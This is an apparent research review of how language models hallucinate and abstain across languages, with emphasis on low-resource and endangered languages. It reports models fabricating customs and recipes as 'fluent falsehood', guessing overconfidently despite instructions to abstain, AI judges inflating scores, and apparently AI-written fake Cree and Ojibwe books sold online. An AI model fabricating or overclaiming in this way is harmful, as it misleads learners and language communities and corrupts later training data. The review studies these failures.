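Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, put 51,133 questions to 11 small open-weight models. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles in 30 languages other than English, and the models answered without seeing the articles. A language model fine-tuned to mark false words then compared each answer with the article. The team estimated that 7% to 12% of tokens were false, depending on the model. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.8%) and Hebrew the highest (16.8%). Neither a language's share of Common Crawl nor the size of its Wikipedia predicted its rate.

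In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) used a test called MultiWikiQHalluA, which gave five open models a Wikipedia passage and asked questions about it in English, German, Danish or Icelandic. A detector flagged at least one error in 1% to 7% of English answers and 18% to 60% of Icelandic ones, with German and Danish in between. The 60% came from a tiny model. The other four ranged from 18% to 27% in Icelandic and 1% to 3% in English.

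Both results can be true, because the first test required knowledge of the world and the second only required the model to stick to a text. The 30-language study also used different questions for each language, drawn from that language's Wikipedia, so the Hebrew questions may have been harder than the Sindhi ones.

That study also left out languages in which models were likely to err. The team dropped Amharic, Aymara (an Indigenous language of the Andes), Hausa and Tamil after finding that even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test material. Its finding of no link between data and error rates therefore applies only to languages that GPT-4 could already write.

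When researchers ask models the same question in several languages, accuracy is usually lower in the low-resource ones. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) translated factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models they tested were much less accurate in the three South Asian languages. For example, a large Llama model correctly named the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but answered "Albemarle" in Hindi.

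### Answer length and reference texts

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models produce more false words in larger languages, but not at a higher rate. The totals differ because models write longer answers in languages they know better. If a tenth of the words are false in both, a 300-word answer contains 30 false words and a 100-word answer contains ten.

In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had six open models write biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. Another model split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. With English prompts and English Wikipedia as the reference, 74% of the facts in English biographies were supported, compared with 57% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Tamil. But the English biographies contained more facts, 79 on average against 38, so they still had more unsupported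 ones, roughly 21 per biography against 16.

The choice of reference text also changes the score. Chataigner and colleagues prompted models in each target language and checked the resulting biographies against English Wikipedia. Biographies in well-resourced languages such as French and Japanese scored 69%, but the same biographies scored 59% when checked against each language's own Wikipedia. The smaller encyclopedias may omit true facts, and the checking model may also be worse at reading languages other than English. The check was imperfect even in English, where Wikipedia usually scored 90% to 100% against itself.

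The models seldom wrote in Javanese when asked to, and the team discarded answers in the wrong language before checking them. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a benchmark for four Indian languages and English, counts such answers as a separate kind of error. This seems better than discarding them, because an answer in the wrong language may be true and still useless to the person who asked.

### Detectors that miss errors or invent them

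A detector makes mistakes of its own. Its precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are false, and its recall is the share of false tokens that it flags. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tried to correct for both with the formula

estimated error rate = share of tokens flagged × precision ÷ recall.

The table applies it to the two extreme languages. Its first row works backwards from the published estimates.

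| | Hebrew | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens flagged | about 6.7% | about 4.9% |
| Precision | 83% | 82% |
| Recall | 33% | 69% |
| Estimated error rate | 16.8% | 5.8% |

Most of the difference between the Hebrew and Sindhi estimates comes from the correction, because the detector seemed to miss two-thirds of the false tokens in Hebrew. The team measured this on errors that GPT-4 had planted in its own answers. If the detector is better at finding the errors that models make naturally in Hebrew, the Hebrew estimate is too high. In German, the estimate based on planted errors was about a third higher than the one based on human labels. The team had human labels for only five languages, all of them large.

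The Icelandic figures may be too high as well. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detector may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages. They also point out that software trained mostly on large languages splits words in smaller languages into more tokens. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 10% of ten-token answers and 18% of twenty-token answers. Icelandic could therefore look worse than English even if the models were equally accurate in both. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is at least sixfold for every model.

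Simpler scoring methods have problems too. Datta and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained the expected word or phrase. In hand checks, this matched human judgement over 95% of the time in English but only about 88% in the other languages. About one in ten of their translations also contained an error, so some correct answers in Hindi or Urdu probably counted as wrong. Automatic scores can also conflict. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025), models' Mandarin replies scored below 1.5 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap but above 80 on two measures of factual consistency.

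Better detectors of fabrication may not help the speakers who most need them. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) introduced a detector that was about 98% accurate on one English test but struggled most with Amharic, the language with the least training data of the four it covered. In *Halluverse-M^3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models detected fabrication best in English and worst in Hindi.

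### Models that answer "I don't know"

In a survey of earlier research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models hallucinated least in Swahili and Yoruba, both low-resource languages, probably because they often replied "I don't know".

*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) uses "hallucination" in a narrow sense. Native speakers wrote questions in 18 languages and judged whether any of up to ten Wikipedia passages contained the answer. Models read the question and passages and had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". A hallucination was a "yes" when no passage contained the answer, so a model could hallucinate without inventing any fact.

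A model that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero on this test but would miss every answer. Thakur and colleagues reported these misses separately. Llama 2 and Orca 2 wrongly reported an answer in over 88% of the unanswerable cases. Mistral and Llama 3 did so less often but missed the answer in up to 74.9% of the cases that had one. The low hallucination rate in Yoruba could therefore reflect good judgement or an inability to read Yoruba, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

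The set-up may also have made models more likely to answer "I don't know" in these languages. To save money and fit the models' limits, the team cut each passage to its first 375 tokens. Yoruba words tend to take more tokens than English ones, so the models probably received less of each Yoruba passage, and the cut may sometimes have removed the answer.

The same problem affects the 30-language study, where answering "I don't know" adds words to a model's output without adding errors. A hand check of 60 German and Arabic answers from one model found that 5% were of this kind. If the share is higher in Sindhi, part of Sindhi's good score comes from answers that gave the user no information.

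### Bad language and wrong customs

A model can write grammatical Telugu and still describe a custom that doesn't exist. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counted language errors and cultural errors separately. Six models wrote 540 stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indic languages, set in particular Indian cities, towns and villages. The team recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions to each read five stories set in a place they knew. The annotators marked problems in seven categories, including spelling and grammar, clichés, and inaccurate customs or objects.

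The annotators found problems in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story. The categories of problems came from earlier discussions of English stories by GPT-4. In one, a wedding guest wore a mundavalya, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. In another, the priest at a local temple was called Father Thomas.

Stories in the four mid-resource languages, such as Hindi and Tamil, had 56% more problems than English ones. Those in the nine low-resource languages, such as Telugu and Sindhi, had about four times as many. Most of the increase came from linguistic errors, while cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the low-resource languages. Bhagat and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of cultural detail in the stories, which left less to get wrong.

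Error counts are misleading on their own because some stories contain many more cultural references than others. Stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly more problems than those by Llama 3.3, at 3.9 per story compared with 3.5. But Gemini's stories contained 87 cultural references on average, compared with Llama's 46, and Gemini got a much smaller share of them wrong. The annotators also found Gemini's stories more relatable.

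Ignorance explains only some of the errors. The team turned them into 1,683 short questions, and the models answered an average of 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indic languages. Each model correctly answered between 71% and 87% of the questions about errors in its own English stories, so it could often answer correctly about a custom it had misdescribed. But a third of the questions were multiple choice or true-or-false, which are easier than getting a detail right unprompted. The English and Indic questions also differed, because each came from a story in that language, so the 17-point gap can't be attributed to language alone. Only one person read each story, and someone else from the same town might have disagreed about what counted as a cliché.

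### The same questions in English and Igbo

Igbo is a language of southern Nigeria with roughly 30 million speakers. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested eight models on the same questions in English and Igbo. Its benchmark, CAB-Igbo, has 296 questions based on community sources, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. The models answered every question as multiple choice. For 59 questions, they also had to explain the answer in their own words, and a native-speaking linguist scored the explanations.

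The models knew little about Igbo culture even when the team asked in English: 93% of those explanations were mainly fabrication and only 4% were correct. For six of the eight models, adding Igbo to the prompt made no statistically significant difference to cultural accuracy. It mostly made the writing worse, and the two smallest models often broke down completely.

The evidence for this is weaker than "six of eight" suggests. Most models scored so close to zero in English that their scores could hardly fall, and a test with 59 questions and one rater would miss a small decline. The statistical analysis also compared English prompts with prompts that mixed English and Igbo, not with prompts in Igbo alone.

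Gemini 2.0 Flash's average score for cultural accuracy rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo. Perhaps its training on Igbo text gave it information that it couldn't retrieve when prompted in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using cultural questions in 14 languages and in English translation. It also includes questions that need no cultural knowledge, which should help to separate a model's cultural knowledge from its ability to process the language.

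The format of the questions matters more than the language here. GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87% of the 59 questions but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. This may partly explain why the models in *TALES* appeared to know so much about India. India is also probably better documented in English than Igbo customs, and *TALES* included stronger models.

Automatic scoring would have hidden most of the problem. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other seven models' explanations and compared its scores with the linguist's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two sets of scores agreed at 0.83 on language quality but below 0.12 on cultural accuracy, where Gemini's scores were too high. This is unsurprising, since a model can detect that an explanation of the kola nut is well written without having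 learned what the kola nut means.

### A gas stove in the recipe

Most of the evidence on endangered languages is about food. For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 recipes in ten languages of eastern India, nearly all from rural women, and had six models translate some of them into English. In a recipe for star fruit and fish curry, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the star fruit to bamboo shoot, left out the cook's mortar and pestle, and added a cutting board and a gas stove.

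The team then gave the models background on each language and its speakers, some sample translations, and guidelines on preserving cultural terms. Every model improved. Mistral's translations went from nonsense, scoring 1 out of 5, to usable, scoring 4 or more. Gemini now got the star fruit and the mortar and pestle right, but it still added a chopping board, which cooks in these communities almost never use.

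Without the extra context, models sometimes wrote a different recipe, especially for Bodo and Kaman-Mishmi. They replaced silkworms with mushrooms or ordinary meat. Joshi and colleagues call this "fluent falsehood" because the English reads well and only someone who understands the original can tell it's wrong.

The team had human translations for only three recipes per language, so the comparison covers only about 30 recipes. Two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did most of the scoring, and people checked a sample. Scoring was easier than in the Igbo study because the judges could compare each output with a human translation. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have favoured it because they belong to the same model family. To avoid this kind of bias, Uzor and colleagues did not have Gemini judge its own answers.

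Models can be given context only if someone has written it, and automatic search is a weaker substitute. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions that came from 11 language groups rather than being translated from English. Retrieved documents gave the models only limited and uneven gains on obscure cultural facts.

### Old models and large languages

Most of the models behind these numbers are out of date. Thakur and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. The Igbo study came out in 2026 but tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were well behind the best models by then. Even the strongest models in the Indian story study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Larger models generally made fewer errors in these studies, so today's best models probably do better, perhaps much better in languages such as Icelandic and Igbo. But the problem remained in July 2026,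 when *MSQA* reported that strong multilingual performance could still mask poor cultural knowledge.

The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. Icelandic has few speakers, but it is the everyday language of a whole country. The 13 Indic languages in *TALES* each have millions of speakers. Only Joshi and colleagues set out to test endangered languages, and their list includes Sadri, with about 5.1 million speakers, and Ho, with about a million. Kaman-Mishmi is critically endangered, but the evidence about it consists of three recipes. Models probably do worse still in a language with a few hundred speakers and almost no text, but nobody has measured how much worse.

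### What silence in one language would prevent

Most of the extra problems in the low-resource stories were linguistic errors. A model that abstained in languages such as Telugu would not teach those errors to learners, which would prevent a good deal of harm.

Abstaining in low-resource languages would not prevent false claims about Telugu culture in English. The gas stove appeared in an English translation, and models misexplained Igbo customs in English as readily as in Igbo. Sending users to English could expose them to more false claims about customs, since the English stories in *TALES* had twice as many cultural inaccuracies as those in low-resource languages. Abstaining in Igbo would also have removed Gemini 2.0 Flash's best answers about Igbo culture.

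To prevent cultural fabrication, a developer therefore has to decide for each subject how confident a model must be to answer, and apply that standard in every language. If a model's confidence about a funeral custom is too low for it to describe the custom in Igbo, it shouldn't describe it in English either. A model that withholds a greeting from the learner who wants it, but confidently explains in English when elders use it, may still mislead her.

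## Whether models can tell when they do not know

For a model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, a developer needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. There are several ways to get this estimate from a language model, but most work worse in languages with less training data. As a result, models are worst at choosing when to abstain in these languages, where they most need to do so.

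### Five ways to estimate confidence

Suppose a model has drafted a greeting for the learner, and its developer wants software to decide whether she should see it.

The estimate of a model's confidence that takes the least computation uses token probabilities. The model assigns each token a probability as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole phrase. Four tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.66. This number measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the answer is right. A correct greeting with three accepted spellings may score low because the model divides the probability among them. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the model only has to pick a letter, which is one reason researchers use them so often.

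The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This method can be used with any chatbot, including those whose makers don't reveal token probabilities. But the number is generated text, and a model may write "80%" just because people often write it.

Software can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree, though this takes more computing than asking once. For example, it might ask for a greeting ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words. If eight of the ten replies match, the confidence is 0.8. This method can detect a model that invents a different phrase each time, but not one that has learned a neighbouring language's greeting instead and repeats it every time.

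In self-review, the software prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. The developer can use either the verdict or the probability that the model assigns to the word "True".

An internal probe uses a model's internal calculations, rather than what the model writes about itself, to predict whether its answer is right. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers record these lists for thousands of answers they have already marked right or wrong, then fit a simple formula that predicts the mark from the numbers. For a commercial chatbot, only the company that runs it has the access needed to do this.

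### Calibrated but useless

A good confidence score is well calibrated and ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated and still rank its answers badly.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in eight families of fairly small models. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A group with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, for example, has a gap of 20 points. On exam questions translated by humans into 14 languages, Meta's LLaMA3 had an average gap of 4.6 points in English and 23.1 in the other languages.

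LLaMA3 gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 80% of the time in English but only 64% of the time in other languages. Ranking the answers at random would give 50%.

The Yoruba results show why both measures matter. LLaMA3's calibration gap was only 8 points, much smaller than in Spanish or German. But it answered just 27% of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. Its confidence was low throughout, which matched its accuracy. It was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only 58% of the time, so hardly any confidence threshold would have separated the few answers it knew from the rest.

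Poorly calibrated models can also be either underconfident or overconfident. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, so a threshold set in English would make it abstain too often. Aya, which was designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English, and would answer too often. Qwen3 was trained on text in 119 languages, and its calibration gap was nearly the same in English (12.1 points) as in other languages (13.7). Its ranking was still worse outside English (73%) than in English (82%). Broader training data seems to fix calibration more easily than ranking.

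### Three critics in related languages

In 2024, Feng and colleagues became the first to test abstention across languages, using GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, which are all old models now. Their questions, machine-translated from English into 26 languages, covered general knowledge and common sense. The seven languages they classed as low-resource were Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada, each with many millions of speakers.

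Researchers first tested methods developed for English, scoring each on how often it correctly chose whether to answer or abstain. Random guessing would score 50%. With Aya-13B, scores were up to 20.5 percentage points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The largest drop was for a method that has the model ask for more information, which fell from 61.5% to 41.0%, worse than random guessing.

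Aya-13B's stated confidence was not a useful basis for abstaining in low-resource languages. It gave the same score, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so it would answer nearly everything with a threshold of 0.75 and almost nothing with a threshold of 0.85. In well-resourced languages, its scores varied between 0 and 1 and were informative.

Feng and colleagues then designed a form of self-review with three steps.

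1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes a paragraph on whether that answer is correct in each of three languages related to the language of the question. For Tamil, these might be Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada.
3. It reads the question, the answer and the three paragraphs, and judges whether the answer is true or false. If it decides on "false", it abstains.

The software chose the related languages using a database that compares languages by features such as grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography. As controls, the team tried criticism in the question's own language, in English only, and in languages picked at random.

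The method raised scores in low-resource languages by up to 9.2% in relative terms over the best earlier method. With GPT-4 on the general knowledge questions, the share of right decisions in these languages rose from about 62% to 68%, compared with 79% in high-resource languages.

Criticism in related languages seems to work because the critics disagree. Several criticisms in one language tended to repeat each other, while those in related languages conflicted more often, and the final decision was most accurate when they did. If a criticism in Malayalam supports the answer and one in Telugu contradicts it, the model has some evidence that its knowledge is unreliable. When GPT-4 answered the knowledge questions, criticism in English did about as well as criticism in the question's own language (both around 61–62%), so using the best-resourced language gave little or no advantage.

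Using a different critic also helped in the low-resource languages. When Aya-13B criticised GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's score in those languages rose from 68% to almost 72%, though its score in the high-resource languages fell. Aya-13B was much weaker overall, but its developers had trained it specifically for multilingual use.

Feng and colleagues found that a model's decisions to abstain don't carry over between languages well enough to test a question in English and apply the same decision in Tamil. Among three low-resource languages, the model abstained in only one language on more than half of the questions where it abstained at all.

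### What later methods changed

Mistaken criticism can lead a model to keep a wrong answer, as *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example of criticism in Chinese and Bengali. The paper's method therefore checks whether to use the criticism at all. The model first judges its answer three times without criticism. Three matching verdicts indicate a fairly stable judgement. The model then judges the answer again after reading criticism in several languages, with three rounds in each. If the criticism shifts the verdicts by less than the first three verdicts differed from an even split, the method ignores it. Otherwise, the method takes a majority vote over all the verdicts in all the languages.

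The new method improved only slightly on Feng and colleagues' method. With GPT-4o, the share of right decisions rose from 72.5% to 73.8% on knowledge questions and from 73.0% to 75.4% on common sense. With ChatGPT on common sense, an older consistency-based method beat both. The new method also needs far more computing because, with three languages, it calls the model about 22 times per question, compared with five for Feng and colleagues' method. A company that answers millions of questions a day would find that much extra computing hard to justify for a gain of one or two points.

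Self-review also depends on the language of the instruction that asks for the verdict, which most studies overlook. An application might put an English instruction around a Hindi question and a Hindi answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) varied the languages of the question, answer and instruction separately for ten small open models. Changing only the instruction's language shifted the calibration gap by up to 4 points. When the answer was in the same language as the question or the instruction, the models' confidence was better at ranking correct free-text answers above incorrect ones, but it was no better calibrated. Calibration was poor in every case, with average gaps of 27 to 37 points. A developer who tests self-review with English instructions and later translates them would need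 to test it again.

### Signals inside the model

Several teams have found better evidence of doubt inside models than in what they write. Nguyen and colleagues, whose work on ignored warning signs is discussed above, traced how models come to ignore them. In ten models, a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, determined whether the model answered or abstained. Components in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, while those in later layers pushed it towards abstaining, but often too weakly. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no answer. A small program that read these components directly made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often and wrongly abstained less than half as often. All the test questions were in English.

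Zhou and colleagues found that a model's confidence in English was best calibrated at its final layer, where it picks the next token. In most other languages, confidence was better calibrated a few layers earlier and then got worse. They suspect that the last layers adapt to English because most of the later training is in English. Developers can read confidence from the better layers without retraining the model, but they must first find those layers, and the version of the method that adapts to each language needs marked answers in that language.

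Small languages would benefit most from a probe that needs no marked answers in the language where it is used. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on French answers and applied it unchanged to English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. With Qwen3 on one set of factual questions, it scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 82% of the time in both French and Spanish, 73% of the time in Polish and 70% in English. Probes trained on each of those languages did only slightly better in Spanish and eight or nine points better in Polish and English. The model's internal signs of uncertainty in French therefore seem very similar to those in Spanish and somewhat similar to those in Polish.

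Calibration transferred less well, with an average gap of 12 points in French and 20 to 24 in those three languages. A borrowed probe could therefore rank answers usefully even though its scores meant something different in the new language. The developer would still need marked answers to choose the score below which the system should abstain.

All six languages have plenty of text, and ranking generally weakened as languages became less similar to French. A probe trained on Spanish might work for Papiamentu, which shares much of its vocabulary with Spanish. Expecting the probe to work for Quechua or Inuktut assumes much more, and Kyriakou and colleagues didn't test any languages like these.

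### The same threshold in English and Tamil

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what happens when a developer sets a threshold in English and uses it in other languages. The researchers tested 25 leading open "decision models" in 14 languages. These models give a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. One might decide whether a voice request means "turn on the lights", or whether a message is harmful. They are closer to the systems that Yao and colleagues tested on voice requests than to chatbots, but the test isolates the problem well because it uses the same questions in every language.

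Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by only 1.8, so confidence did not fall as much as it should have. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 7.3 points and confidence by 3.9.

For each model, the team found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. At these thresholds, the models answered 85% of the English questions on average. In Tamil, the same thresholds led them to answer 80% of the questions and get 90% of those right, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. When the thresholds were raised enough to reach 95% in Tamil, the models answered only 60% of the questions.

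Part of that loss comes from poorer ranking. Confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap more in Tamil than in English, so a threshold that removes enough wrong Tamil answers also removes many right ones. If the Tamil scores were only too high by a constant amount, a developer could correct them and lose little.

### Three settings per 1,000 questions

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
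|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 850 | about 807 | about 43 | 150 |
| Tamil, same threshold | 800 | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Tamil, threshold reset | 600 | 570 | 30 | 400 |

Resetting the Tamil threshold prevents 50 wrong answers and costs 150 right ones. Suppose again that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining scores zero. The looser setting then scores 720 − 80c and the stricter one 570 − 30c. The stricter setting is better when

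570 − 30c > 720 − 80c, or 50c > 150, or c > 3.

A Tamil speaker gains from the stricter setting only if a wrong answer harms her more than three times as much as a right one helps her. The decision rule gives the same result, because the model is right on 75% of the 200 questions it answers only in the looser setting, and 0.75 is the threshold for c = 3.

At c = 1, which might suit a request to play a song, the looser setting scores 640 points and the stricter one 540. At c = 19, the figure used earlier for medical advice, the looser setting scores −800 and the stricter one scores 0. A developer who required 95% accuracy in every language for the sake of equal treatment would protect Tamil speakers asking for medical advice but make them worse off when they ask for a song.

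Whether the stricter setting is better depends on what the user gets when the model abstains. If each abstention is worth v points, the stricter setting, with its 200 extra abstentions, is better when c is above 3 − 4v. A referral worth half a right answer lowers the break-even value of c from 3 to 1. If silence leaves the user a quarter of a point worse off, the break-even value rises to 4. Offering a good dictionary link may therefore justify abstaining more often as much as a better confidence score would.

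The Somali news classifier described earlier had a lower break-even point, about 1.2, because its extra answers were correct only slightly more than half the time.

These figures average over very different models. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A developer serving Tamil speakers could probably avoid much of the trade-off by starting from another model. Extra training helped less. When Du and colleagues added 2,000 Tamil examples to Qwen3.8's training data, its Tamil loss shrank from about 20 points to 14. With 8,000 examples, it was still 12. Gemma 4, a Google model, lost only about 4 points before any such training.

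Results also varied by task. The models identified the topic of a text about as well in other languages as in English, but they lost an average of 20 points in Tamil on academic subject knowledge. In Swahili, overconfidence grew most on safety judgments, such as whether a message is toxic. A single threshold for all Tamil tasks would be too strict for sorting news by topic and too lenient for history questions.

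If anything, the study understates the problem. A language model had translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, and the models found such translations easier than human ones. On one reading test, they scored 15 points lower in Tamil than in English when a human had translated the questions, but only 6 points lower when a machine had. People don't write like translation software, so the 15-point drop is probably closer to what Tamil speakers would experience.

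### A few hundred marked answers

To reset the threshold, a developer needs a set of questions in the language with checked answers, though very few by the standards of AI training. Fifty questions brought the models' accuracy on accepted Tamil answers to 93.4%, against a target of 95%. Two hundred brought it to 94.5%, and 500 to 94.8%.

Setting a threshold takes a lot of work in a small language. Du and colleagues could use existing multiple-choice tests, but most languages have none. A fluent speaker has to read each of a chatbot's free-text answers, and at two minutes per answer, 500 answers take nearly 17 hours. The right threshold depends on the task, so greetings, recipes and medical questions would each need their own set of answers. A speaker would also have to mark new answers for each new version of the model. In a language with a handful of elderly speakers, they might otherwise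 have spent those hours teaching.

Using another model to grade answers can hide accuracy gaps between languages. When Yeom and colleagues used an automated judge on multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy appeared only 4 percentage points lower in Hindi than in English. Checking the chosen options against the answer key showed a gap of 20 points. The judge had accepted many wrong answers. It was more reliable on free-text questions, where it agreed with human reviewers over 80% of the time and tended to be too strict.

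Translating an existing English test is also risky. Professional translators translated the exam questions in that study, but reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 question-and-language combinations they checked. In 23 of those 38, the answer options no longer matched the English ones. A threshold set on such questions would partly reflect translation errors.

None of the 14 languages Du and colleagues studied is endangered. The weakest results were in Tamil and Swahili, which each have tens of millions of speakers and a large written literature. In a language with a few thousand pages online, accuracy would presumably be lower and confidence would be worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, as LLaMA3's near-random confidence in Yoruba suggests. At some point a model would have to abstain on almost everything to reach 95% accuracy, and the developer might as well disable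 the language for tasks that need that accuracy.

### Models that guess and models that decline

The developer's training choices also affect how often a model abstains. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark designed to reveal this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that models must answer thousands of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering without web access. The instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" measures guessing. It is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't fully right, which also include partial answers and admissions that the model didn't know.

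In autumn 2026, the rates varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the other published scores imply a rate of about 69%. All three had the same instruction to abstain when unsure.

The most accurate model can still be less reliable than one that gets fewer questions right. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the list, at 68%. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That means it guessed on about 69% of the questions it didn't get right (22 out of 32). Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong.

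Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. That is a good trade only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. If the penalty is three times the credit (c = 3), Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When it came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get for declining every question, and the best scored 4.8. A year later the best score was 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Methods that failed with Aya-13B and GPT-4 may well work better with models like these. Differences in how often models guess also suggest that companies can make a model much more willing to abstain.

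However, this is not evidence about low-resource languages. The sample questions that Jackson and colleagues publish are all in English, and Artificial Analysis breaks down its software engineering results by programming language but gives no results by human language. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could hold in Tamil, or the model could be as overconfident there as the decision models were. A learner who picks a chatbot for its caution in English has no published figure for its caution in the language she is learning.

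## What fabricated language material does outside the laboratory

When a chatbot gives a learner a wrong greeting, the mistake may affect only that learner. If someone prints it in a book or posts it on a website, other learners can pick it up and software can collect it as training data. The best-known cases involve books sold on Amazon, disaster-relief documents in Alaska and articles in small Wikipedias. AI very probably wrote the books, and machine translation produced much of the nonsense in the Greenlandic Wikipedia. People probably produced the Alaskan documents by copying from an old collection of folklore.

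### Thomas Bear's Cree adjectives

Amazon sold *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, credited to Thomas Bear, whose biography described him as a distinguished expert in the language. Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree, had never heard of him, which is unusual because the circle of instructors is small. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* reports that Lewis skimmed the sample text and sensed within seconds that something was wrong. Most of the words were mistranslated or made up. For example, the book translated *nikan*, which means "in the front", as "all". Lewis also said that Cree, a verb-based language, doesn't fully have adjectives.

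Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought a book on Ojibwe verbs by "Noah Whitecloud". It belonged to a series with nearly identical covers, priced at 45 to 65 Canadian dollars. The book looked like a good resource at first but was full of wrong translations, according to Becking in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*. Becking adds that sellers have exploited Inuktitut and Yurok in the same way.

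Amazon removed the adjectives book and several other titles after APTN News asked about them. A handful of similar books stayed on sale. The Ojibwe series disappeared after complaints on social media but returned under new listings. In 2026, experts were still warning about AI-made dictionaries, elders' teachings and history in CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026).

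Nobody has identified the seller or proved that AI wrote the books. APTN News ran the Cree book's introduction through three AI detectors, and all three rated it 100% AI-generated. But such detectors make mistakes, and the result for the introduction is weak evidence about the Cree entries.

Better evidence comes from *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (Arppe, 2024), in which a University of Alberta linguist checked the first entries for Plains Cree verbs and nouns in the same series. Five of the eight verbs and three of the seven nouns were entirely wrong. The entry for "time" was *amisk*, which means "beaver", and the entry for "want" was *niteh*, "my heart". The verbs, in order, were have, do, be, know, get, go, come and want. This looks like a list of common English verbs with Cree-looking words filled in, which would also explain a book of adjectives for a language that barely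 has them.

Arppe first feared that someone had scraped the university's own Cree dictionary, but found no sign of direct copying. The free version of ChatGPT produced similar gibberish when asked for the ten most common Cree verbs with example sentences. It gave the meaning of *nīhithaw* variously as "to sleep", "you" and "happy". When Arppe asked only what *wapahtam* means, ChatGPT correctly answered "to see". The books could therefore have come from ChatGPT or any other model that completes a list whether or not it can translate the words correctly.

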